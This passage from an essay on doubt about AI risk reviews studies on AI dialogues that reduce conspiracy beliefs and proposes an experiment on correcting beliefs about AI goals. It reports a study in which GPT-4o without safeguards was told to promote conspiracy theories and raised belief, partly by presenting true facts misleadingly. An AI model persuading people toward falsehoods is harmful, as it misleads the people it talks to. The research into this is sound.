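This defence applies to doubt about whether AI will develop dangerous goals, but not to the beliefs that engineers write a model's behaviour line by line or that reward cannot change a system that feels nothing. Both beliefs are false, and people can check them without trusting anyone who warns about extinction.

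### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Researchers have run much better experiments on correcting conspiracy beliefs than on correcting beliefs about AI, though doubting AI risk is nothing like believing in a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then argued against it, responding to their particular reasons, while a control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent, according to corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The effect was still there two months later, and it occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

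Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why these conversations work by removing possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The conversations still worked when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's answers. A single message tailored to the person's reasons also worked. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

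Some people might have admitted that their evidence was bad while still believing the theory. To check for this, Costello and colleagues had one group rate a version of the theory that left out the evidence participants had cited. That group also became less confident in the theory after hearing their reasons refuted, which counts against substitution as a general rule. The success of the single message suggests that the AI didn't need to answer new reasons as people thought of them.

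But conversations like these can also make people's beliefs less accurate. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans chose conspiracy theories they were unsure about, and the researchers told the AI to argue for or against them. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference between the sizes of these effects was not statistically significant. A fact-check rated about 91 per cent of the theories as false, yet people thought the AI's arguments were stronger when it argued for them.

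So an argument that persuades people is not necessarily true. If a talk or a chatbot conversation makes people more or less worried about AI, that alone doesn't show that the change is justified. Checking each fact isn't enough to judge an argument either. When the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it promoted the theories much less effectively but still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by presenting true facts in misleading ways.

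The new false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and they had the AI rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This may not be evidence against continued influence, because the researchers asked people directly whether the theory was true. The warehouse students might also have answered correctly if asked directly whether the closet had been empty.

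Beliefs about AI's goals may be harder to correct in this way. Whether the moon landings happened is a question of fact, but two people can agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether to say it has goals. A conversation could settle what they mean by "goal", but it can't supply facts about systems that nobody has built.

### Which explanations fit the same results

Most studies of AI risk measured people's worry without checking whether their beliefs about AI goals had changed. A small change in worry is compatible with all five explanations. It could also mean that the argument was about something other than goals, as with several of Field's texts, or that the study had too few participants.

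Substitution and reasonable refusal are especially hard to tell apart, because in both cases a person may accept that AI can have goals and then point to the off switch. The difference is whether they already trusted the off switch and have good grounds to. Chi's account and continued influence are also hard to separate, since under both a plain denial should have little effect and a fuller explanation should have more. Someone who finds a ruthless machine hard to imagine might lack a category for it, or might be assuming, as Byrnes suggests, that every mind cares about approval.

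An experiment could separate some of these by giving everyone the same short refutation of the claim that AI can't have goals. One group would read only that. Each of the other groups would read it with one change:

| Change to the refutation | Explanation it would support if it worked better |
|---|---|
| Adds examples of unfeeling things that steer towards outcomes | AI is in the wrong category |
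| Adds a new explanation of why AI usually obeys | Continued influence |
| Adds that an AI system may not care about approval | Intuitions about motivation |
| Comes from someone who would lose money if people believed it | Reasonable refusal |

Participants would rate their other reasons for not worrying before and after reading, to show whether they substitute one reason for another. They would also answer questions about new situations, since people who accept a correction may not apply it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 400 people per group, or 2,000 in all. That is slightly fewer than took part in the experiments for *Just the Facts*.
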